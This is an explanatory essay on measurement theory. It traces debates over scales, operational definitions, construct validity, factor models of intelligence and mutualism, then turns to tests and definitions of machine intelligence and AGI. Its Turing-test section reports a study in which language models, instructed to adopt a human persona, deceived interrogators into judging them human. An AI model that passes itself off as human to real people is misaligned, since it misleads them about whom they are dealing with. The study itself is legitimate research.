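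Modern timekeeping carries a similar risk. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) describes Tal's account of how laboratories calculate world time as an average of many atomic clocks, giving more weight to those that have stayed closest to earlier averages. This works well against a single bad clock, but if most of the clocks drifted together, the method would give them more weight than an accurate one. The best protection is to compare instruments that work in different ways, as Hacking saw with microscopes.

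Isaac accepts that scientists go round these circles, but he thinks that successful measurement tells us about more than our own instruments. His main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance called a mole. Jean Perrin worked it out from the random jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron using drops of oil, and dividing the charge of a mole of electrons by this gives the same number:

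96,485 ÷ (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹) ≈ 6.02 × 10²³

The Brownian motion that Perrin used as evidence was a nuisance to Millikan. Other scientists got similar values for Avogadro's number from the blue of the sky and the glow of hot objects. All of these methods depend on the assumption that matter consists of particles, so Isaac doesn't count their agreement as independent evidence for particles. But since none of them presupposes a value for the number, he concludes from their agreement that something in the world must be fixed, even if our theories describe it badly.

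Chang replies to realists that truth, understood as correspondence to reality, "is beyond our reach". We can never compare a thermometer reading with the temperature itself. For him, convergence means stability, which gives scientists something to build on but need not mean they are approaching the truth. He is right that we can't make this comparison, but that doesn't explain why such different methods give the same number. Isaac's limited conclusion seems to fit cases like Avogadro's number better than the case of cast iron, where there were fewer methods and they were much less precise.

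Even so, a fixed feature of the world doesn't determine the scale we use for it. Thomson's 1848 and 1854 scales differed, though both were equally independent of any particular substance. A reading of 200 °C on an air thermometer was about 180 on the 1848 scale. In modern terms, the earlier scale is logarithmic. On it, a gas that expands by 37% between 0 and 100 would expand by another 37% between 100 and 200, and absolute zero would be infinitely far down. Physicists could have kept this scale and rewritten their equations to suit it. The equations would still have been true, though many would have been more awkward.

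Chang goes further and says that the "real" values of a quantity come into being only when scientists successfully connect the abstract concept to physical operations. This is plausible for the number a scale assigns to a temperature, such as 180 or 200, but not for everything we say about temperature. Wedgwood's table lists copper as melting at a lower temperature than silver, but copper actually melts about 220°F higher. Both of Thomson's scales put copper above silver, as would any scale that assigns higher numbers to hotter things.

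### Provisional definitions in psychology

Some philosophers defend a moderate operationalism that fits this picture. On Feest's account, psychologists define their terms only partially and temporarily, and they use an operational definition as a tool for starting research. A psychologist can start by defining hunger as time since feeding, learn from her rats how hunger affects behaviour, and then change the definition to account for sick rats. But she always has to ask whether her procedure measures hunger.

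Elina Vessonen defends a moderate operationalism that avoids this question. She thinks researchers may sometimes define a concept by a test, for example by letting "happiness" mean a person's score on a certain questionnaire, while accepting that other definitions exist. There is then no gap between the score and what it measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she considers this view compatible with a cautious realism about psychological attributes. The drawback is that researchers learn less from the results. If richer people score higher on one questionnaire but not on another, both findings can be correct, and we can't conclude from either whether money makes people happier in the ordinary sense.

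Tal doubts that repeated correction can do for well-being questionnaires what it did for thermometers. Dalton and De Luc disagreed about heat, but they could have agreed that a thermometer is bad if it gives different readings in the same bath. Psychologists can also make a questionnaire more consistent, but whether it should ask about pleasure, satisfaction or achievement depends partly on what makes a life go well, which is an ethical question. Two groups that answer that question differently could both keep improving their questionnaires without their results ever converging.

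## Intelligence tests and the search for something behind the score

People who did well on one intelligence test usually did well on the others, which gave designers of these tests an advantage over designers of happiness questionnaires. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether the scores correlate because the tests all measure a single attribute.

### What the tests test

Edwin Boring wrote the best-known sentence in this argument in 1923, four years before Bridgman's book appeared. US Army psychologists had recently put the average "mental age" of American adults at about fourteen, which alarmed the public. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, published in *The New Republic* in 1922, the journalist Walter Lippmann criticised the tests and warned that because their results are numbers, people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule. He thought it was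 a quite different sort of measure, since a foot rule measures length, which we have learned to isolate in anything from an army to a heap of bricks.

Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, in the same magazine, began with what testers had observed. People's scores differ widely, and trying hard on a second attempt changes them little. Different tests produce roughly the same differences between people. Children improve until about age fourteen on average, and mostly keep their rank as they improve. Boring concluded that psychologists had to start by defining intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test, or "what the tests test".

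Boring called this a narrow definition, to be used "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", though people often quote the phrase as if it were his whole view. He would have preferred a technical term, because the everyday word "intelligence" covers much more. Under his definition, the army's result was not alarming, because it meant that one capacity stops growing in adolescence, much as height does a few years later, while people presumably keep gaining skill and knowledge all their lives.

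Boring then extended the definition himself. Most intelligence tests were collections of smaller tests, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, and these smaller tests correlated less with each other than complete tests did. He explained this by supposing that each small test measures a special ability as well as a "common factor", which is intelligence. When testers add up the scores, the special abilities roughly cancel out. He compared intelligence to an engine's power and a special ability to a machine that uses the power for a particular job.

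This explanation doesn't fit Boring's definition very well. If intelligence is whatever a test tests, a knack for arithmetic that raises someone's score is part of intelligence. Boring said that it isn't, so he was already using the word for something that each test measures imperfectly. He returned to the definition when critics complained that timed tests penalise slow, careful people. He answered that such people have less power, like a car going up a hill in low gear, and that any smoothness in their ride is "not intelligence as the tests test it". That is true by definition, so it can't show that timed tests are good.

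### From definitions to indicators

Psychologists who took up Bridgman's ideas in the 1930s made a similar change, often without noticing. Tolman measured a rat's demand for food by withholding food for a set time and counting how often the rat would cross an electrified grid to eat. The number of crossings rose for the first 48 hours without food, stayed level until 96 hours, and then fell. If crossings defined hunger, a rat would become less hungry after four days without food. Green points out that the rats had reached the limit of their running ability and later grew weak.

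Tolman treated the crossings as a sign of hunger, so he never drew the absurd conclusion. Bridgman had wanted operations to replace unobservable concepts. Tolman instead used operations to make such concepts respectable, which Green describes as turning operationism "inside-out". In 1943, the Yale psychologist Clark Hull even wrote that the moral of Bridgman's book was that scientists infer hidden variables from observations.

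Hull had misread Bridgman, but his version is closer to what most psychologists now mean by an operational definition. It avoids the problem of too many concepts, since loudness and blood pressure can both measure the same anger. Green objects that it also brings back the question Bridgman was trying to get rid of, which is what we are referring to when we talk about something nobody can observe.

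### Meaning from a network of laws

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) offered an answer. Psychologists can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, which everyone accepts as a test of spelling, but they have no such standard for anxiety. If they choose one, such as a psychiatrist's opinion, they face the validation regress, for which Cronbach and Meehl borrowed the phrase "infinite frustration".

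Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. At least some of the laws must involve observations. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network connects them to the same construct. Physicists can therefore speak of the temperature of both the Sun and a gas in a laboratory, which Bridgman's overlap rule would not allow because no thermometer works in both places.

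Their main example is an imaginary test, X. Students who score higher on X tend to sweat more from their palms when told they have failed a psychology exam, with a correlation of 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) X might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since failing an exam upsets ambitious students too. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with how tense a student's friends say he is, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. The theory that X measures anxiety can explain all of these correlations. If X has almost no correlation with students' career aims or values, the ambition theory looks much less plausible.

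When measures that ought to agree do agree, psychologists now call this convergent evidence. The lack of correlation with career aims is discriminant evidence, which matters because we would learn little about anxiety in particular from a test that correlated with everything.

A real example was a scale from a Minnesota personality questionnaire, which psychologists had developed using psychiatric patients diagnosed as "psychopathic". Hunters who had carelessly shot someone, pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and professional actors all tended to score high on it. No single type of behaviour could sensibly define what these people had in common. But specialists asked to predict the hunters' results always named this scale, another one, or both. A prediction is much better evidence than an explanation thought up after seeing that actors score high.

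Cronbach and Meehl also described a correction process like Chang's. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first gained acceptance because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists would trust the score and ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding the child back. This change could be progress, as when thermometers corrected people's sense of warmth, or it could be misplaced loyalty to a test. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a tester who always blames the theory when it conflicts with his test is on the way to delusion.

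### Does the network stop the regress?

Cronbach and Meehl in effect gave up the demand that every term have its own operational definition, and allowed constructs to help define each other. A law about anxiety may involve stress, which needs laws of its own, and the network contains circles of definitions. But it does more than spread the regress over more terms, because it also includes statements about sweat and exam results, which people can check without a theory of anxiety.

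Whether this works depends on how much the network contains. For example, a network might have two constructs, anxiety and ambition, and two laws: both constructs make students sweat when they fail, and both make them study longer. Swapping the words "anxiety" and "ambition" leaves the laws unchanged, so the laws don't determine which construct is which. We could distinguish them by adding a law that electric shocks disrupt the thinking of anxious people but not of ambitious ones.

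Cronbach and Meehl accepted that psychologists' networks are sketchy and that their constructs are vague as a result. The psychologist Denny Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, is harsher and calls these networks "nomological sketchwork". He cites a study in which several theorists each defined intelligence a little differently, and he doubts that there is a single theory of intelligence that could give the word its meaning.

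Psychologists may also disagree about what a construct covers. If one uses "aggression" only for open attacks and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggression and the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that users of a construct need to accept substantially the same network before they can validate a test publicly. Part of their answer is again Boring's, that the regress ends in agreement. They also held that changing the network in effect redefines the construct. Taken strictly, this would mean two psychologists with different theories of anxiety are not disagreeing about anxiety at all, which is hard to believe.

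### One factor behind several tests

The simplest precise version of Boring's common factor is a statistical model. Suppose we put all the scores on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, is 1. A person's score on test i is then

scoreᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

where F is the person's level of the common factor, on the same kind of scale. The loading λᵢ is how strongly scores on that test depend on F, and the error eᵢ covers everything else, including special abilities and luck. F is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model posits to explain why scores vary together.

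The model assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with F and with each other, so F is the only reason that any two tests correlate. To find the correlation between tests i and j, we multiply each person's two scores and average the products across people. Every term that contains an error averages to zero, which leaves λᵢλⱼ times the average of F². That average is 1, so the correlation is λᵢλⱼ.

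Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their correlations are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work backwards. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests i and j, then

λ₁² = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃ = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

so the first loading is 0.8, and she can find the others in the same way.

This success is no evidence for the model, because she has used three correlations to find three unknowns. If the last correlation had been 0.50 instead of 0.42, she would have got loadings of about 0.73, 0.76 and 0.65, and the model would still have fitted perfectly. Any three positive correlations allow a solution unless one is smaller than the product of the other two.

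A fourth test puts the model at risk, because there are now six correlations and only four loadings. If the new loading is 0.5, the fourth test should correlate 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the first three. We can divide four tests into two pairs in three ways, and each time we can multiply the correlations within the two pairs:

- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

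The products match because each contains all four loadings once. If the third and fourth tests both involved reading long passages, they might correlate 0.50 instead of 0.30. The first product would then be 0.28 while the others stayed at 0.168, so a single factor couldn't explain the correlations. With real data the products never match exactly, and researchers have to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

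The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores that the factor accounts for, so a factor with a loading of 0.6 accounts for 36% of them. Boring did not square the correlation when he wrote that a capacity with a correlation of 60 percent with intelligence consists of about 60% intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl used squares to set limits on what a test measures. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge is at least 16% irrelevant. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, perhaps at least 36% of it is relevant. The share due to creativity would then be between 36% and 84%.

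Psychologists usually need several factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, to explain scores on a large collection of intelligence tests. These factors correlate with each other, which many psychologists attribute to a general factor, g, that influences all of them. Researchers now fit similar models to the benchmark scores of AI systems.

### Is there an attribute, and is it a quantity?

Even when the model fits, F might be only a convenient summary of the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the model makes consistent sense only if one believes that the latent variable exists. One reason to agree is that when psychologists add a fifth test, they say they are measuring the same factor more accurately. If F were only a summary of four scores, adding a fifth test would produce a different F.

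In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden turned this realism into a definition. A test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this view, validity doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so an early thermoscope could validly measure temperature long before physicists had a good theory of heat. Correlation alone doesn't make a test valid either. Children with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age, but measuring their feet is not a valid vocabulary test.

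This definition handles disagreement well, because two psychologists with different theories of anxiety can argue about the same thing as long as there is an attribute they are both referring to. But it seems too broad. If a vocabulary test is in very small print, differences in eyesight cause differences in the scores, so by this definition the test would be a valid measure of eyesight. To rule out such cases, a realist needs to explain how the attribute produces answers. The definition also does not end the validation regress, because psychologists still need evidence that the attribute exists, and most of that evidence will be the kind Cronbach and Meehl described.

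Borsboom and his colleagues add that the causal claim is about differences between people and may not apply within one person. Faster typists may make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have practiced more, but any one typist will probably make more mistakes if she speeds up. Similarly, a factor that explains why Ann scores higher than Ben need not be something in Ann's head that produces her answers. To show that it is, researchers would have to study how individuals solve the problems.

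The Australian psychologist Joel Michell accepts realism but argues that psychologists have generally assumed, without testing, that attributes like intelligence are quantities. We can put people in order of intelligence without knowing whether the gap between scores of 100 and 110 is as large as the gap between 120 and 130. Length is different, because we can lay a two-metre rod and a three-metre rod end to end and get five metres, and we have no similar way to add one person's intelligence to another's.

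There is an indirect way to look for such a structure, which Michell has urged psychologists to use. Suppose that the chance of solving a problem depends on a person's ability plus the problem's easiness. Ann does at least as well on a medium problem as Ben does on an easy one, and Ben does at least as well on a hard problem as Cat does on the medium one:

Ann + medium ≥ Ben + easy

Ben + hard ≥ Cat + medium

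If we add these together and cancel what appears on both sides, we get Ann + hard ≥ Cat + easy. So Ann must do at least as well on the hard problem as Cat does on the easy one. If she reliably does worse, ability and easiness don't add up the way quantities would. Passing this one check doesn't prove that ability is a quantity, but the usual practice of adding up correct answers doesn't test that assumption at all.

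Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, makes a related criticism that explains Lippmann's unease about the foot rule better than he did himself. When we weigh apples, they act on the scale, and we can trace the kilogram to a known reference. Their price is also a useful number, but it depends on the market and is not a physical property of the apples. Uher thinks psychological scores are more like prices. They can predict how people will do, but they get their meaning from comparisons with other people, not from a unit of intelligence.

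Michell's demand seems reasonable for anyone who wants to say that one person is twice as far above average as another, and the one-factor model relies on such differences whenever it multiplies F by a loading. The demand is less of a problem for the realist definition of validity. A test could show whether children understand that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount, even if that understanding comes in a few distinct stages rather than in degrees.

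### The same correlations without a common cause

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues made the most direct challenge to g in 2006, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They asked readers to imagine a survey of small lakes in which the good lakes have cleaner water, more plants and more kinds of fish. A statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but that factor need not reflect one hidden cause. Clean water helps plants and plants help fish, so the measurements rise together.

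Their model, called mutualism, treats mental abilities in the same way. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop good strategies for solving problems, for example, and good strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. Each ability xᵢ grows at a rate aᵢ towards a limit Kᵢ, which depends on things like the size and speed of the relevant part of the brain. The other abilities help it to grow beyond that limit:

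dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is how fast the ability is growing, Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities.

Van der Maas and his colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When they chose everyone's limits independently and let no ability help another, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When they gave the limits a common cause, by making them correlate 0.5, the abilities also correlated about 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well. They then made the limits independent again but let the abilities help each other, setting every M to 0.05. The abilities still correlated about 0.5 and one factor still fitted well, although no common cause was present.

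We can check this with some algebra. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the others. Solving the 16 equations gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

If a girl's limit for memory is one unit higher, her memory ends up about 1.14 units higher, and each of her other 15 abilities ends up about 0.19 higher. The sum of the limits affects every ability, so people with a high sum do better at everything. This produces a correlation of 0.51 between any two abilities.

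A one-factor model in which every loading is about 0.71 gives exactly the same correlations. All three products in the four-test check would be equal, so adding a fourth test, or many more, could not distinguish the two explanations. The sum of the limits isn't a single attribute, though it may resemble g. One person can have a high sum because of an excellent memory, and another because of a gift for language.

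Mutualism can also reproduce more complicated results. When the researchers made the abilities reinforce each other strongly within four groups and weakly between them, they got four factors with a general factor above them. This flexibility makes the theory harder to test, because it could fit many patterns of correlation given enough freedom to choose the values of M.

An older theory also explained the correlations between tests without g. Edward Thorndike and Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small, unrelated mental processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Critics replied that some very narrow tests are closely related to g, and that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to have a lot in common. Van der Maas and colleagues note that this theory gained little acceptance,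 but it is another reason not to infer a common cause from correlations alone.

### Telling the explanations apart

Scores collected at one time may fit both g and mutualism, so researchers need to see how abilities change. Mutualism implies that a child with a large vocabulary should later gain more in reasoning than other children, and that a child who reasons well should gain more in vocabulary. Researchers who followed children aged six to eight and people aged 14 to 25 found this pattern in both directions, and a mutualism model described the changes better than a model based on g. This is the best evidence for mutualism so far. But the studies covered only a few abilities, and something the researchers didn't measure, such as good teaching, could have helped the children who were already ahead.

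Mutualism also accounts for a 1949 finding that children's test performance in their first three years had essentially no correlation with their performance at 18. The correlation was high by later childhood. In the simulations, abilities begin unrelated to their final levels and become better predictors of them as they grow. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that theories of g include little about development. This is more a gap in those theories than evidence against them, since tests for babies may measure quite different things from tests for adults.

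Experiments would be more convincing. Suppose a treatment raises a common cause F by half a standard deviation. In the earlier example, each test's average score should rise by half its loading, or 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 for the four tests. If a teacher instead improves only the ability specific to the first test, the other three scores should stay the same under the common-cause model. Under mutualism they should rise too, but later and by less, and the gains should follow the links between abilities. The experiment would have to last long enough for one ability to affect another, and its results would mean little if the lessons only taught children how to take tests.

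Finding the common cause would be even stronger evidence. If F were the speed of some process in the brain, people with the same speed would differ on the tests only because of errors, and their scores on different tests would not correlate. Psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, and there is good evidence that such factors matter, but none has been generally accepted as the single cause of g. Van der Maas and colleagues take this as support for mutualism. The support is fairly weak, because researchers may have considered the wrong candidates, and because g and mutualism could both be partly right. The limits on children's abilities could have some common causes, such as nutrition, while the abilities also help each other grow.

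If mutualism were the whole explanation, an IQ score would still predict how people do at school, but it would be a summary of many abilities, like an index of a lake's health. By Borsboom and his colleagues' definition, the test would not be a valid measure of general intelligence, because no such single attribute would exist to cause the scores. Boring's narrow definition would then fairly describe the total score, but not the memory and reasoning that go into it.

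## Defining machine intelligence by a test

Schools used intelligence tests for a century while psychologists argued about what the scores measured. It is harder for companies and lawmakers to leave such a question unresolved if a contract changes when somebody builds artificial general intelligence, or if a bill would send people to prison for building a superintelligence. They need a rule for deciding whether someone has built such a system, and the simplest rule is a test.

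British drink-driving law shows how a test can replace a disputed judgment. Until 1967, prosecutors had to show that alcohol had made a driver unfit to drive, and witnesses could disagree about how unsteady he had been. Parliament then made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. A blood sample can now settle whether a driver was over the limit. Police can also compare one driver with another, and a court can't raise the limit for a driver it favours.

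An agreed test of machine intelligence would have the same advantages. People who disagree about what "intelligent" means could still agree about whether a system had passed, and they could compare this year's systems with last year's. Nobody could change the standard after seeing the result, as a company might do to announce a breakthrough, or a sceptic might do to defend a prediction that there would never be one.

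### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence in 1950. He thought it would be absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by looking at how people ordinarily use those words, since that would amount to holding an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince her that they are the person. If she can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) summarises his reasoning that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not.

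Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the imitation game. He therefore treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, which means he was not a strict operationalist about thinking. His position partly answers critics who find the test too hard because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

Turing left many details open, including who should play and how often the machine has to win. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

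### Language models play the game

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers to play Turing's game. In each round, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side, then decided which was the person. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

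Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the real people it played against. LLaMa won 56%, ELIZA 23% and GPT-4o 21%. But GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did this well only when instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in under five words and doesn't pretend to know much. When instructed only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa 38%.

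Whether those last two results count as passing depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen required a win rate not significantly below 50%, which neither system achieved among the students. Both would pass if we used Turing's prediction as the pass mark, since a system would then need to win only 30% of its games.

Another weakness of the 50% rule is that a system can pass because there were too few games to show a difference. With the character instructions, LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against students, or 45%, which is not significantly below half. At the same rate over ten times as many games, it would have failed. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly for this reason, and its clear failure shows that their experiment could detect a large difference. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is well above half, so its pass does not depend on having too few games to show a difference.

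Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness, and they did not conclude from GPT-4.5's performance that it is intelligent. The interrogators' behavior supports this description of the game. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to seeming human in 1950, but that a machine now also has to hide how much it knows.

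Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, instead kept the test as evidence of humanlike intelligence but denied that any language model had passed it, because none of the earlier studies had followed Turing's instructions exactly. In their version of the three-player game, only one participant mistook the model for a person. Their paper lists GPT-4 among its keywords, and the related GPT-4o won only about a fifth of its games against Jones and Bergen's players, so the choice of model may explain the result just as well as the rules do. Still, the dispute shows that "passing the Turing test" is not yet a single operation. Before the test can settle anything, people have to agree on the rules, the players, the pass mark and the instructions that a model may receive.

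### Ten abilities and an average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes far more of these choices explicit. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To turn this definition into a score, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by applying factor analysis to many collections of human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests to measure them, and weighted them equally in a total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

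The table gives each ability as a percentage of its maximum.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
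| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so its 57% score doesn't measure today's best systems. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing what it learned, a combination no well-educated adult has.

The definition is less operational than it looks, because two assessors can choose different questions and get different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a collection of well-defined tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can check a system by hand and use the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions also makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the answers.

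Hendrycks and colleagues also chose equal weights, to reward breadth. The choice matters less here than one might expect. Earlier versions of the theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Merging them again, by averaging the two scores (0% and 40% for GPT-5) and dividing the total by nine instead of ten, raises GPT-5's overall score from 57% to 61% and GPT-4's from 27% to 28%.

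### A different average of the same scores

The choice of average matters much more. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a system offset a complete failure in one ability by excelling at others. The geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, doesn't allow this.

Suppose system A scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, while system B scores 50% on all ten. The ordinary average is (9 × 90 + 0)/10 = 81% for A and 50% for B. The geometric mean is also 50% for B, but it is zero for A because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. The two averages therefore rank the systems' general intelligence in opposite orders, even though they use the same test results.

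The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. If A improves from 0% to 1% on its worst ability, its ordinary average rises from 81% to 81.1%, but its geometric mean rises from zero to about 57% (the tenth root of 90⁹ × 1).

Fourati avoids choosing between the two by using a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, AGIₚ is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's coherence score is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24%, more than three times GPT-4's 7%. Its ordinary average is higher, more than halfway to AGI, but only about twice GPT-4's.

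The coherence score also depends on arbitrary choices. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces zeros with 0.000001 to prevent this. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. The range from −1 to 1 is also a matter of judgement.

Fourati's main argument is that abilities depend on each other. People reason with the help of working memory, for instance, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. This is a good reason to doubt the ordinary average, but not a good enough reason to adopt the geometric mean. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could hardly form any new long-term memories of facts or events, yet he still scored above average on an IQ test. It would be misleading to ignore his amnesia, since he could not live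 independently, but it would be stranger to say that he had no general intelligence.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than its ordinary average to its results on ARC-AGI-2 (about 18% and 10% for two versions of the model). This is weak evidence for the coherence score, because the percentages are on different scales and a harder set of puzzles would have lowered the ARC-AGI-2 results without making GPT-5 any less coherent. To show that the coherence score is better, researchers would have to find that it predicts something, such as which systems can do a whole job without help, more accurately than the ordinary average.

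### Comparing rival definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI into five kinds by the criterion they use. Some use performance on cognitive tasks. Others, including the one in OpenAI's charter, use economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* rates systems by depth and breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues test systems for human mental abilities, and François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. A sixth position is that no single definition is possible or even desirable, because people value different abilities.

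The June 2026 framework rates an example of each kind on how well it could settle a public dispute about whether a system is AGI. The criteria are whether competent people would agree on the test's result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it states if a system must set its own goals, whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and whether its results keep the same meaning over time.

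| What the definition counts | Clear test | Breadth | Position on autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

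None of the definitions gets a high rating for stability, although stability is one of the main reasons for wanting a test. Chollet's foundation, for example, openly replaced its first benchmark and explained why, but scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from an established theory, but they can still change the tests and the weights.

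These ratings are the judgement of one person, Aguilera Briones, who also chose the definitions and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The ratings also depend on what the definition is for. Someone who wants to forecast the effects of AI might prefer the economic definition, while someone who wants an early warning might accept a vague definition that sometimes gives false alarms.

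The framework is most useful when Aguilera Briones applies it to the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On the evidence of 2024 and 2025, the claim holds if AGI means task performance and everyone accepts the choice of tasks. It fails if the system must match the adult on all ten abilities, even though both definitions compare it with the same adult. The claim can't be judged under the economic definition without evidence about jobs, and Google DeepMind's scale places the systems at its lowest level, "Emerging". The claim also failed under Chollet's definition, partly because the best entry in a 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 had solved only 24% of the puzzles. That result is out of date, since GPT-5.6 Sol has scored 92.5% on the benchmark outside the competition. The other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same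 up-to-date results.

### Definitions in contracts

Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition, who decides whether a system meets it, and what they stand to gain. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why this matters. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly decided whether it had built AGI, and the decision would affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. According to press reports in late 2024, a private agreement between the companies also tied AGI to systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit. That is an operational definition of a sort, but someone could apply it using financial figures alone, without examining what the systems can do.

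In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights until AGI, and that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they removed much of what had depended on AGI. Under the new terms, published by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. In July, Malik (2026) reported another revision in which Microsoft gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, though the April terms had already made the licence non-exclusive.

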